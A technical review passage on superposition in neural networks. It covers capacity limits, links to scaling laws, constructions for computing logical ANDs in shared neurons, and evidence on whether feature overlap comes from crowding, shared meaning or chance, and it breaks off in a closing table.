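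The five capacities in the pentagon add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and the total can never exceed d. To see why, suppose the directions span the space, and let A be the d×d matrix Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ. The denominator of Cᵢ is then wᵢᵀAwᵢ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀA⁻¹wᵢ. Summed over all features, these upper bounds equal the trace of A⁻¹A, which is d. Separating one feature from the rest therefore leaves less capacity available for the others.

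When this budget is divided in the best way, every feature that shares would gain equally from a little more capacity. A feature that would still gain more than this at capacity 1 gets a dimension to itself, and one that would gain less even from its first bit of capacity gets none. Spreading capacity over many features lowers the loss if the gain from extra capacity shrinks as a feature's capacity grows. If the gain increases instead, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

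Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that must output Σ vᵢxᵢ², using d neurons that each square their input. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let κ be the average of xᵢ⁴, the fourth moment. Increasing the capacity C of a feature with importance v then reduces the loss at the rate

2·[(κ − 1)v / (2 + (κ − 3)C)]².

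This rate falls as C grows only if κ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, so features share dimensions only above that threshold. Rarity raises κ because a feature that is usually zero must take large values on the remaining inputs to keep its variance at 1. For a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on a range centred at zero, κ = 1.8/p, so sharing is possible when p is below 0.6.

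Rarity also widens the range of importance over which features share. In this model, a feature shares if its importance is between 2/(κ − 1) and 1 times the level at which it would get its own dimension. At p = 0.5 that range runs from 0.77 to 1, so only features of nearly equal importance share. At p = 0.01 it starts at 0.011, so features that differ in importance by a factor of almost 90 can share.

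Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold of 3 is specific to this task and loss, but the qualitative result holds more widely. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and with a smoother activation function, common features were again either stored or left out entirely, and a region of sharing appeared as features became rarer. The geometry of sharing depends much more on the details of the network than the benefit of rarity does. In the quadratic model, features that shared formed one large group instead of many pairs and polygons.

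### From interference to scaling laws

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference explains part of this pattern. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. They controlled the amount of sharing by changing the weight decay, a training rule that normally pulls weights towards zero. A reversed version pulled every feature direction towards length 1, so the network represented every feature.

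When the network represented only the most frequent features, its loss matched the total frequency of the missing ones. This loss follows a power law in the network's width, d, only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α − 1).

When all features were represented, the loss came mainly from cross-talk. The squared size of the cross-talk is proportional to the squared overlaps, which average about 1/d once features far outnumber the d dimensions, so the loss should fall as 1/d. The measured loss did so for several quite different frequency distributions. When the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the many rare features had larger overlaps and the loss instead fell as 1/d^(2(α − 1)). Among networks of equal width, those with more sharing also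 had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured overlaps in the output head, the final matrix that converts activations into a score for every possible next token. The squared overlaps between its rows fell roughly as 1/d. Fitting the models' losses as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^a gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published figures for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

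The exponents are close to 1, but this is weaker evidence that interference determines the loss than it may seem. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/d, so finding this in the output head does not show that overlaps there determine the loss. Liu and colleagues did not measure interference in the layers before the head, where most non-token features would be. The wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and they acknowledge that depth contributes separately to the loss. They also cite an earlier theory in which the same 1/d law arises because extra neurons repeat a task and average out their noise.

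### Tests from 2026

Even in the toy model, the 1/d law holds only under a certain condition. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model with 10,000 equally common and equally important features, about 50 of them active at once, without fixing how many it would represent. In narrow networks, these equivalent features still split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length. The first group, the represented features, was always larger than d, so these networks shared dimensions among some features while leaving others out. As width increased, the represented group grew until it included every feature.

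The width at which this happens is of order k·log(N/k), where k is now the average number of active features. Leaving out a feature adds the same loss at any width, but the loss from representing it falls as 1/d, so beyond some width representing it is always better. Below that width, the total loss is roughly proportional to k and depends only weakly on d. Far above it, the total loss is proportional to (k²/d)·log(N/k).

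The square comes from the bias that filters out absent features, which must exceed cross-talk whose variance is proportional to k/d. That bias adds a squared error of order k/d to each of the k active features, or k²/d in total. Liu and colleagues had found a loss roughly proportional to k, but in networks with 1,000 features and at most about seven active on average. In the newer result, loss rises considerably faster as more features become active. For a million features with 100 active, and again ignoring constants, the transition comes at 920 dimensions, the same as the compressed-sensing estimate. Language models with widths in the thousands could therefore be in the 1/d regime, though nobody has established what k is in a real model.

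In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) try to separate the effects of width and depth on loss in real models. They describe the loss as the sum of a term for limited training, a term proportional to 1/d, where d is the width, a term proportional to one over the number of layers, and a constant. The formula fits both Pythia and Chinchilla losses well. But the main fits fixed the width and depth exponents at 1 and adjusted only the coefficients, so they show that a 1/d term is compatible with the data but don't rule out other exponents. For Pythia, the width and depth terms and the constant come from six models, and Liu and Gore call that evidence less conclusive than their evidence on training time.

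Their formula also predicts how a transformer's best shape changes with size. The parameter count is roughly proportional to d² times the number of layers, so with both exponents equal to 1, the best ratio of width to depth is constant and the best depth grows as the cube root of the parameter count. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew faster, as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because the formula describes large models. Liu and Gore also estimate that width-to-depth ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible part of the loss by less than 5 percent, which makes the best depth hard to measure precisely.

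The main rival explanation derives the exponents from the data. If a model learns features in order of frequency and the frequencies follow a power law, the loss follows one too, even without interference. Token frequencies have α close to 1. With that α, the loss in Liu and colleagues' model would fall far more slowly with width than real losses do when features share little. But a model's features need not have the same frequencies as tokens, and α = 1.9 would produce the observed exponent without any interference. Training language models on data with altered feature frequencies could distinguish the two explanations. If interference sets the exponent, it should stay near 1 over a wide range of frequencies while the coefficient changes. If the data set it, the exponent should change with the frequencies.

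## The case that computing, not storing, sets the limit

Most of the toy models that show the benefits of sharing only compress features and restore them. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, for example by detecting that a text is both in French and about cooking. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, a network can compute far fewer features in this way than it can store.

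Storing features places few demands on the weights because any set of near-orthogonal directions works, including one drawn at random. The directions need not reflect which features belong together. A layer that computes new features must hold that information in its weights, and a layer of width d has only about d² of them. At d = 12,288, that is 151 million weights, while a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees room for 2×10¹³ stored directions. If each direction held the combination of a particular pair of earlier features, the layer would have to specify 2×10¹³ pairs with 151 million numbers.

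### Counting the tasks

Suppose a network has N output features, each the AND of two input features, which equals 1 only when both are present. The same architecture must handle every task of this kind, and only its weights change from task to task. Two different tasks need different weights, because identical weights give identical outputs, which would be wrong for at least one task. There must therefore be at least as many weight settings as tasks.

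With the N pairs fixed, changing which output computes the AND of which pair gives a large number of tasks. Three pairs allow 6 arrangements, and N pairs allow N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1). Telling these tasks apart takes log₂(N!) bits, which is about N·log₂N when N is large. For a million ANDs, log₂(N!) is 18.5 million bits.

If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of N·log N weights to compute N features. With a fixed number of layers, each with d² weights, its width must be at least of order √(N·log N), whereas storing N features takes only on the order of log N dimensions. A network of width d can therefore compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. At d = 12,288 and 16 bits per weight, one table of weights can distinguish the arrangements of about 96 million outputs. This is less than one output per weight, and about 200,000 times fewer than the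 number of directions available for storage. Shi and colleagues limit the comparison to networks of fixed depth, which matters because extra layers add weights without adding width.

Allowing some mistakes lowers the requirement only modestly. The proof tests the network on N inputs, each containing exactly one of the pairs, because a network could score well on most other inputs with few active features by always answering 0. It then uses a collection of tasks in which any two disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of the test inputs. If a network errs on at most a fraction ε of them, its outputs match its own task more closely than any other in the collection, so the task can still be identified from its outputs, as in an error-correcting code. The collection contains at least ((1 − 2ε)N)! tasks, so with errors on a tenth of the test inputs, a million ANDs still need 14.5 million bits.

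The bound applies to most tasks in a large family and implies nothing about any single function. For example, computing the AND of every possible pair in a fixed order is a family of only one task, so specifying the task takes no bits. A trained language model is also a single function. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* suggests applying the bound to every function the model's architecture could have learned. This would require sufficiently different training data to lead to different functions, which the paper does not try to prove.

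The count also assumes that the order of the outputs matters, which may not be true if later layers can learn where to find each feature. If only the set of ANDs matters, an error-free network still needs on the order of N·log N bits when the chosen pairs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. The proven requirement falls to order N when the chosen pairs are a sizeable fraction, or when the network may make errors. Even then, the number of computable features is at most on the order of d², so the gap between computing and storage remains.

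### Many ANDs from few neurons

One neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, computing every pairwise AND of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do it with far fewer by using each neuron for many pairs.

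In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a linear readout averages all the neurons that connect to both. When both features are present, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1. When only one is present, a neuron in the group outputs more than zero only if it also connects to another active feature. Few neurons do, so the average stays low.

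If 10,000 neurons each connect to any given feature with probability 0.05, any two features share about 25 neurons. When five features are active, the readout for a pair averages 1.15 if both of its features are active, 0.20 if one is, and 0.02 if neither is. The readout with one active feature varies by about 0.09 from case to case, so a threshold near 0.7 separates nearly all the true ANDs from the false ones. The same 10,000 neurons serve all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features.

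For a fixed number of active features, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The width needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only as a power of log N. This is consistent with the counting bound because computing every pair is a single task, and the readouts, which differ from pair to pair, are not part of the layer.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases. Finding an AND in a network's activations therefore does not show that training put it there, or that later layers use it.

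So far, each input feature has had an input of its own. In a deep network the inputs are themselves in superposition, so each neuron has to read its features from the activations, and with few features active each reading is off by about 1/√d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a neuron in this construction connects to about N/√d features. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about

√(N/√d) · (1/√d) = √(N/d^1.5)

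To keep interference small, the width d must exceed roughly N^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give that width in their abstract, although one of their theorems gives √N.

### Removing errors between layers

A network that computes in several steps also has to stop its errors from building up. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. The correction layer gives every feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons. It reads each feature, writes +1 or −1 to the feature's neurons if the feature is present, and then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

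The rounding function is a staircase built from ReLUs. The step from 0 to 1 is 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Any noise smaller than one third disappears. Errors remain where three or more active features share a neuron, because the staircase stops at 2, but such collisions are rare when few features are active. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer and has a width of about N^(2/3)·k² can simulate a logical circuit N gates wide, using twice as many layers as the circuit has. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible share of the inputs that activate at most k features at every step.

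These results describe networks as they become very wide, and they omit large constants. At d = 12,288 with one active feature, the noise formula gives √(N/1.36 million). Keeping every neuron within one third of its correct value then limits N to about 10,000, fewer features than neurons. Each feature is spread over about 110 neurons, so the network could tolerate some rounding errors, but each staircase also takes eight ReLUs. At this width, the method gains little or nothing over giving each feature its own neuron.

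There is weak evidence that real networks correct errors in some way. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on the smallest GPT-2 model in which small changes to the activations hardly altered the output, as one would expect if later layers removed such changes.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* reduces the width to about √N·log N for N chosen pairs, if at most two input features are active. Its main method assigns a random set of neurons to each output instead of each input. Both inputs of an AND write to that AND's set, where a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both are active. The layer therefore assigns no neurons to pairs outside the chosen N.

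This method suits inputs that each contribute to only a few outputs. An input that feeds many outputs would affect much of the layer and interfere with the other ANDs, so the construction handles such inputs separately, using sets of neurons assigned to the inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required network size by about k·2^k·log N. At k = 10, the factor k·2^k alone exceeds 10,000, so the construction approaches the lower bound only when very few features are active.

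### Two standards for a correct layer

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare two definitions of success for a layer that may make errors. The layer reads the AND of every pair from N randomly chosen directions, of which k are active. A separate unit for each pair adds the readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without cross-talk, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2.

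One standard requires the average number of wrong outputs per input to approach zero, and the other requires the probability that every output is correct to approach one. The first is stricter because errors come in groups. If an absent feature reads unusually high, it can trigger false ANDs with many of the active features at once. A rare input with many errors adds a lot to the average but only slightly lowers the probability that every output is correct.

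The most dangerous pairs have exactly one feature present. Each of these k(N − k) pairs can be plotted as a point in a plane, with the errors in its two readings as coordinates. The points form a grid, because each combines one of k errors on active features with one of N − k errors on inactive ones. The grid fills a rectangle, or a box when gates have more inputs. The average number of errors does not depend on which pairs share a feature, so it can be calculated as if the points were independent. The outer edge of independent points would be a circle (a ball in higher dimensions), and the rectangle fits inside it.

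In units of √(k/d), the largest errors on active and inactive features are about A = √(2·ln k) and B = √(2·ln(N − k)). With the threshold at 1.5, a false AND needs a combined error of 0.5, so the layer works reliably once √(k/d)·(A + B) is below 0.5. This gives a width of 4k(A + B)². The other widths follow in a similar way:

| Standard | Threshold | Width needed | For N = 1 million, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
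| Average number of errors approaches 0 | 1.5 | 8k(A² + B²) | 29,500 |
| Every output correct, with probability approaching 1 | 1.5 | 4k(A + B)² | 27,500 |
| Average number of errors approaches 0 | Best choice | 2k(√2·A + √(A² + B²))² | 21,500 |
| Every output correct, with probability approaching 1 | Best choice | k(3A + B)² | 20,600 |

The best threshold is above 1.5 because pairs with one feature present far outnumber pairs with both, which makes false positives the greater danger. At these sizes, the choice of threshold matters much more than the choice of standard. Li and colleagues found the same in simulations with k = 1,024 and N = 1,024⁴. At one width, an adjusted threshold gave perfect outputs in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold of 1.5 gave them in only 2.

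The two standards differ by a factor of two only when inactive features vastly outnumber active ones. In a simulation with N = 1,024⁶⁴, all 4,096 trials had no errors, even though the expected number of errors was 2.8×10¹⁹. No real network has close to that many features, so in practice a layer that meets one standard is close to meeting the other.

Detecting the individual features with thresholds takes a width of k(A + B)², or about 6,900 in the example. Reading the ANDs directly therefore takes only three times the width. But these widths measure only the activation vector that the units read. Each pair still needs its own unit, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Passing all the results on would also give the next layer many more active features to represent, since 100 active features produce 4,950 active ANDs. A deep network has to select which combinations to compute,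 and the counting bound limits how many selections its weights can specify.

### Packing whole networks

Researchers have extended these methods from single gates to whole circuits. They pack T small networks, each c neurons wide, into one large network of width d, assuming at most k of them are active on any input. In the first version, each small network had its own random directions in the large one, and several large neurons held copies of each small neuron. Every large neuron belonged to many small networks, but averaging the copies still recovered the right value as long as few of the networks were active.

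The total number of weights in the small networks limits how many of them fit. Apart from the copying, a large neuron carries the incoming weights of about T·c/d small neurons. Each of these picks up cross-talk from the active networks with a variance of order k·c/d. The total variance is then of order k·T·c²/d², which has to stay small. The small networks together have T·c² weights per layer and the large network has d², so when k is small, they can have almost as many weights as the large network, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. They can therefore have far more neurons than it does.

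This calculation was right for one layer, but the first version underestimated how errors grow over several layers. The weights of idle networks pass noise on, and if nothing stops it, the noise grows by a factor of about √(T·c/d) at each layer. This factor exceeds 1 whenever T·c is larger than d, which is also the only case where packing is worthwhile. With four times as many small neurons as large ones, the noise would double at every layer and be about a thousand times larger after ten.

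The corrected version uses the ReLU to block this growth. It requires each idle network to output exactly zero when it receives only slight noise. A large neuron that serves no active network then stays at zero, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that active networks use. The researchers also assigned the copies so that no two small neurons share more than one large neuron, and reshuffled the assignment at every layer so that the same networks would not keep interfering with one another.

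With these changes, the variance of the noise in active networks grows only linearly with the number of layers. To keep even the worst errors small, T can be at most about d²/(k²c²), again without logarithmic factors. Because the largest errors first appear in the second layer, experiments on networks with a single computing layer miss them.

The researchers then tested the method by hand-setting the weights of a network 1,000 neurons wide. It contained 557 small networks with four neurons per layer, which would have needed 2,228 neurons per layer without sharing. In each small network, two of the four neurons held a point in a plane, and the other two acted as a switch. When the switch was on, each layer rotated the point by a fixed angle. When it was off, the output was supposed to be zero.

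With one small network active, the average error was lower than that of guessing the mean for four of the five rotations, but all 557 networks beat guessing the mean only on the first two. With two active, all of them beat it only on the first rotation. With three active, at least one network did no better than guessing the mean even on the first rotation.

The errors grew faster than the theory predicted because noise turned on the switches of idle networks, which let through more noise and turned on more switches. The predictions held only while T·c²/d² was below about 0.004. At a width of 1,000 with four neurons per small network, this allows 250 small networks, the same number as would fit without sharing. If the same limit applied at a width of 12,288, the large network could hold about 38,000, or twelve times as many as without sharing, so the advantage depends heavily on width. The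 test used a general method with no active error correction, and a design specific to rotations could do better.

These results led the researchers to question whether language models contain huge numbers of independent circuits. A model could use one lookup for facts with the same answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Early attempts to split the weights of models such as the smallest GPT-2 into independent parts also rarely produced more parts than neurons in a layer. If this preliminary evidence holds up, these models are far below the limit set by their number of weights, and a shortage of weights would not explain the interference between their functions.

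### A design without noise

One objection to all these methods is that they allow some noise in the middle layers. A layer can greatly amplify small differences in its input, so a method that works for sufficiently wide networks may need an impractical width, as the rotation test suggests. Another design avoids errors completely if only one small network is active at a time.

This design divides each layer into d/c blocks of c neurons and assigns every small network its own ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The data start in block i, and the input also specifies i and j. In the next layer, a large negative bias switches off every block except j, and the weights from block i to block j carry out the small network's first step. The data then return to block i through different weights for the second step, and continue back and forth until the computation is finished.

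With d = 1,024 and c = 8, there are 128 blocks and 16,384 ordered pairs, so the large network can hold 16,384 small networks, compared with 128 if each had its own neurons. It needs only 135 extra neurons to track the block numbers and two extra layers to load and unload the data. The design works because the small networks share neurons but not weights. At each layer, every small network has its own 64 weights, and together these exactly fill the 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix.

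The scheme fails when two small networks run at once. If one uses blocks 1 and 2 and the other uses blocks 3 and 4, block 1 also sends data to block 4 through weights that belong to a third network. The input must also specify which small network to run, whereas a language model usually has to work out from the text which of its functions to use.

### Whether training produces such arrangements

All of these designs show what a network could do with suitable weights, but training might not find those weights. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* reports one positive result from later work, in which the same researchers and a colleague trained small networks by ordinary gradient descent. They found that the networks had learned to give each output its own set of neurons, as in the construction for ANDs.

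Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 50 neurons on 100 functions, each the ReLU of a separate input. Its loss was lower than that of a model that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, but this is not evidence that it computed 100 functions. In *Compressed Computation Is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a linear term in the training setup that mixed the inputs together. The model got its lower loss by reducing the error from this term.

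Computing more functions could not have lowered the loss much, at least when inputs are active one at a time. Setting each of the 100 inputs to 1 in turn, and writing the network's 100 outputs as a row each time, gives a 100-by-100 table. The correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 50 neurons and a linear readout, the network's table has rank at most 51, counting an output bias, so its squared errors must add up to at least 49. Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gives a total of 50.

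The result depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two functions share a neuron that adds their inputs, and each output takes half of the neuron's value. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, both outputs are wrong by one half, so the squared errors add up to 0.5. If only one function uses the neuron, the error is 0 when that function's input is 1 and 1 when the other function's input is 1, so the squared error also averages 0.5. With fourth powers, sharing the neuron gives a total of 0.125, while using it for only one function still averages 0.5. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a shared code appears when a network trains on a fourth-power loss.

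Noise from earlier layers may also affect which circuits a network learns. In preliminary experiments reported with the packing method, the circuits in networks trained with one computing layer did not settle on small sets of neurons. Adding noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network led each circuit to use only a few neurons, as the theory behind the method predicts. Language models have many layers, but their training loss depends on the probability they assign to the correct next token, so neither the squared-error nor the fourth-power result carries over to them directly.

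## The case that much overlap is not caused by crowding

Features could overlap even in a layer with room for all of them. Training may place two directions close together because the features are related, or two features may start out on the same neuron by chance and stay there. Packing bounds, toy models of rare features and counts of weights all attribute overlap instead to fitting many features or functions into too little space.

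### When interference helps

Suppose two features share one dimension, each occurs on 10 percent of inputs, and they often occur together. Representing them as opposite directions then works badly, because they cancel and both read as zero whenever both are present.

Alternatively, both features can point the same way, each with length 0.71. Reading along these directions returns ½x₁ + ½x₂ for each feature. For feature 1, ½x₁ is signal and ½x₂ is interference from feature 2. When both features are present, the interference supplies the missing half and both read 1. When only one is present, both read 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5.

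If both features are present with probability r, the average error is 2r for opposite directions and 0.1 − r for a shared direction:

| Chance that a feature is present when the other is | r | Error, opposite directions | Error, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 33% | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The shared direction is better once each feature is present in more than a third of the cases where the other is. It also works without a ReLU. The best linear readout explains a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. This fraction is half for independent features and 89 percent in the last row. The drawback is that the two features can't be distinguished when only one is present.

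Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and extend it to many features. The best linear network of width d keeps the d principal components, the combinations of features that vary most in the data. If the N features vary in only d independent ways, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of xᵢ missing from the signal term ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ.

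This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to d, while filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about N. Weight decay therefore favours constructive interference. If 10,000 features fitted exactly into 1,000 dimensions this way, the average squared length would be 0.1, and interference would supply 90 percent of the average reading.

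Elhage and colleagues had found almost the opposite with the same kind of network. They trained it on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features in a set always occurred together. Directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap was mainly between the sets. Related features moved together only when there was less space. When the network had two dimensions for three pairs of features that always occurred together, the two features in a pair lay side by side if they were rare. As the features became more common, pairs began to merge, each into a single direction, and all three had merged once the features occurred on more than about a quarter of inputs.

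The two results differ because of what the related features contain. In Elhage and colleagues' data, the features in a set appear together but take independent values, so each needs to be stored separately. Prieto and colleagues use words that are either present or absent, and a limited number of shared patterns explains much of the variation in which words appear. Overlap between related features helps to the extent that they repeat the same information.

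### Circles and clusters in text

To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues took 10,000 frequent words from a Wikipedia dataset. Each of about 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A network with a ReLU readout compressed each sample's 10,000 values and reconstructed them. The experimenters knew every feature and its direction, which is not the case in a language model.

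At a width of 1,000, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the data, in which January occurs with February and December more often than with August. No month was orthogonal to any other, yet a linear readout explained 98 percent of their variance. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. On its own, "Christmas" produced a readout of only about 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" contributed much of the rest. When all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months did not produce a false "Christmas".

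The reading for "Beatles" depended even more on context. It was near zero when "Beatles" was the only active word, but with the usual surrounding words the network explained more than half of the feature's variance. Interference improved the reading in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false detections that interference would otherwise have caused.

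A map of feature directions can look well organised, with overlap that reflects meaning, even when many of the individual features are barely recoverable. Words with less than 30 percent of their variance explained still formed sensible clusters, because the network had placed them near related words without storing much about each one.

These results depended strongly on width. Clusters were distinct at a width of 200 and weaker at 800, although weight decay restored them. As width increased further, the months became orthogonal, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle below six dimensions, in opposite pairs from six to ten, and in orthogonal directions at twelve. Constructive interference in these networks is a response to limited space, so it is as much evidence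 for the crowding explanation as against it.

### Overlap that remains when there is room

Overlap need not disappear with width if the network learns to predict which words occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), the main examples are word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word from counts of nearby words. Let y be how often two words occur near each other, divided by how often they would by chance. The inner product of their learned vectors is then approximately

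2(y − 1)/(y + 1).

The target for the inner product of two words' vectors is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never appear together. With enough dimensions, the inner products match these targets exactly, provided that the table of targets has no negative eigenvalues. Related words therefore overlap even when there are enough dimensions to give every word an orthogonal direction.

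The same formula explains the circle of months. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and a table with this property has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. The two strongest components place month t at a point proportional to (cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12)), so the months lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely match those in both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of major and minor chords, whose learned embeddings show the circle of fifths from music theory.

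Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence containing two months, and the circle still appeared at moderate width. The time of year affects many other words, and those words still connect the months. Two features can therefore overlap because of their meaning even if they never occur together in the data.

### Structural interference and human ratings

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues distinguish these two causes of overlap in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). Interference is incidental when unrelated features share dimensions to save space. For example, "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share dimensions because they rarely occur together. Interference is structural when the shared dimensions express a relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. Removing incidental overlap would make a representation easier to read, but removing structural overlap would discard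 information.

Their illustration places rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails at opposite ends of a third axis. A list of five directions would omit this grouping. To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues use the d×d matrix Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ, which stays the same if the features are relabelled. Here it has an eigenvalue of 3/2 on the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and 2 on the axis, where two features share one dimension. But the toy models with independent features also learned triangles and opposite pairs. So the eigenvalues can show which features share a subspace, but not whether they share it because of their meaning.

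Human judgements provide an independent measure of meaning. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word averaged 24 ratings on each of the 32 scales analysed. For the same words, Kozlowski and Boutyline averaged the activations that several short prompts produced in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each scale by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad".

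A word's position along a model's direction correlated with its human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. The overlaps between directions also predicted which scales people use similarly. The first three components of the 32 directions explained more than 45 percent of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. Any three would explain 9.4 percent if the directions were orthogonal. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

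These overlaps also affected the models' answers. Moving the representation of "piano" towards "beautiful" made a model more likely to call a piano soft. Across pairs of scales, such side effects tended to be larger where the scales overlapped more. The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects.

Crowding does not easily explain overlaps that match human judgements so well, since 32 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically overlap by only 0.02. However, the measured directions may not be the model's own features. Suppose a model has orthogonal features for goodness, appearance and manners. If the beauty scale combines goodness and appearance equally, and the kindness scale combines goodness and manners equally, the two scales overlap by 0.5 even though the features do not overlap. The study shows that the directions for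 related concepts overlap, but not whether this is because the model's features overlap or because the concepts share features.

### Sharing by accident

Unrelated features can also share a neuron when there are plenty of neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) traces this to random starting weights. In the simplest case, a network with at least as many neurons as features learns to reconstruct inputs that contain one feature at a time. It reads each feature along the direction used to store it, then applies a ReLU. Training penalises the sum of the absolute activations.

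Each feature starts with small random weights on every neuron. Training increases these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks each by the same amount. The larger weights grow and the smaller ones vanish until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight. Any two features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/d, where d is the number of neurons.

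If the two weights have the same sign, each feature triggers a false reading of the other, and this interference pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron holds x₁ − x₂ and the ReLUs remove the interference, so nothing separates the pair when only one feature is active at a time. Half of the roughly N²/2d collisions have opposite signs, which leaves about N²/4d shared neurons. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons at a width of 256 and four at a width of 4,096, and experiments over that range agreed well with it. The expected number falls below one only when the width exceeds 16,384.

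If both features sometimes occurred together, separating them would reduce the loss, but gradual training might still not separate them. Suppose feature 2 gains a small weight s on an unused neuron. When both features are present, the output for feature 2 is s² instead of 0, so the squared error falls by about 2s² on those inputs. But the penalty rises in proportion to s, which is larger than s² when s is small, so the first step towards separation raises the total loss. Occurring together could still keep the features apart earlier in training, before they settle on one neuron.

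Lecomte and colleagues show that noise in the neurons can also produce accidental sharing, and they consider their explanation compatible with crowding. This kind of sharing depends on something that favours individual neurons, such as the penalty on activations. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all the directions in the residual stream together need not change what the model does, so accidental sharing is less likely to explain overlap there.

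### What crowding still explains

A shortage of dimensions forces a minimum amount of overlap, which neither relatedness nor accidents can remove. For a million features with directions of length 1 in 12,288 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 80 on average. Twenty close relatives, each with an overlap of 0.5, would contribute only 5 to a feature's total. Training can determine which features overlap, but most of the total would still come from features with little in common.

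Related features could still cause most of the cross-talk because they tend to be active at the same time. Five active related features with an overlap of 0.5 would add 2.5 to a reading if each had value 1, compared with about 0.09 from 100 active features with random directions. The added amount may improve the reading if the feature being read is present, but it causes a false detection if that feature is absent and nothing cancels the excess. A separate readout direction could remove much of the excess. The average overlap in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much its features interfere with one another.

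### Telling the explanations apart

Three measurements could separate crowding, shared meaning and accidents, although each has complications:

| Measurement | Crowding | Shared meaning | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
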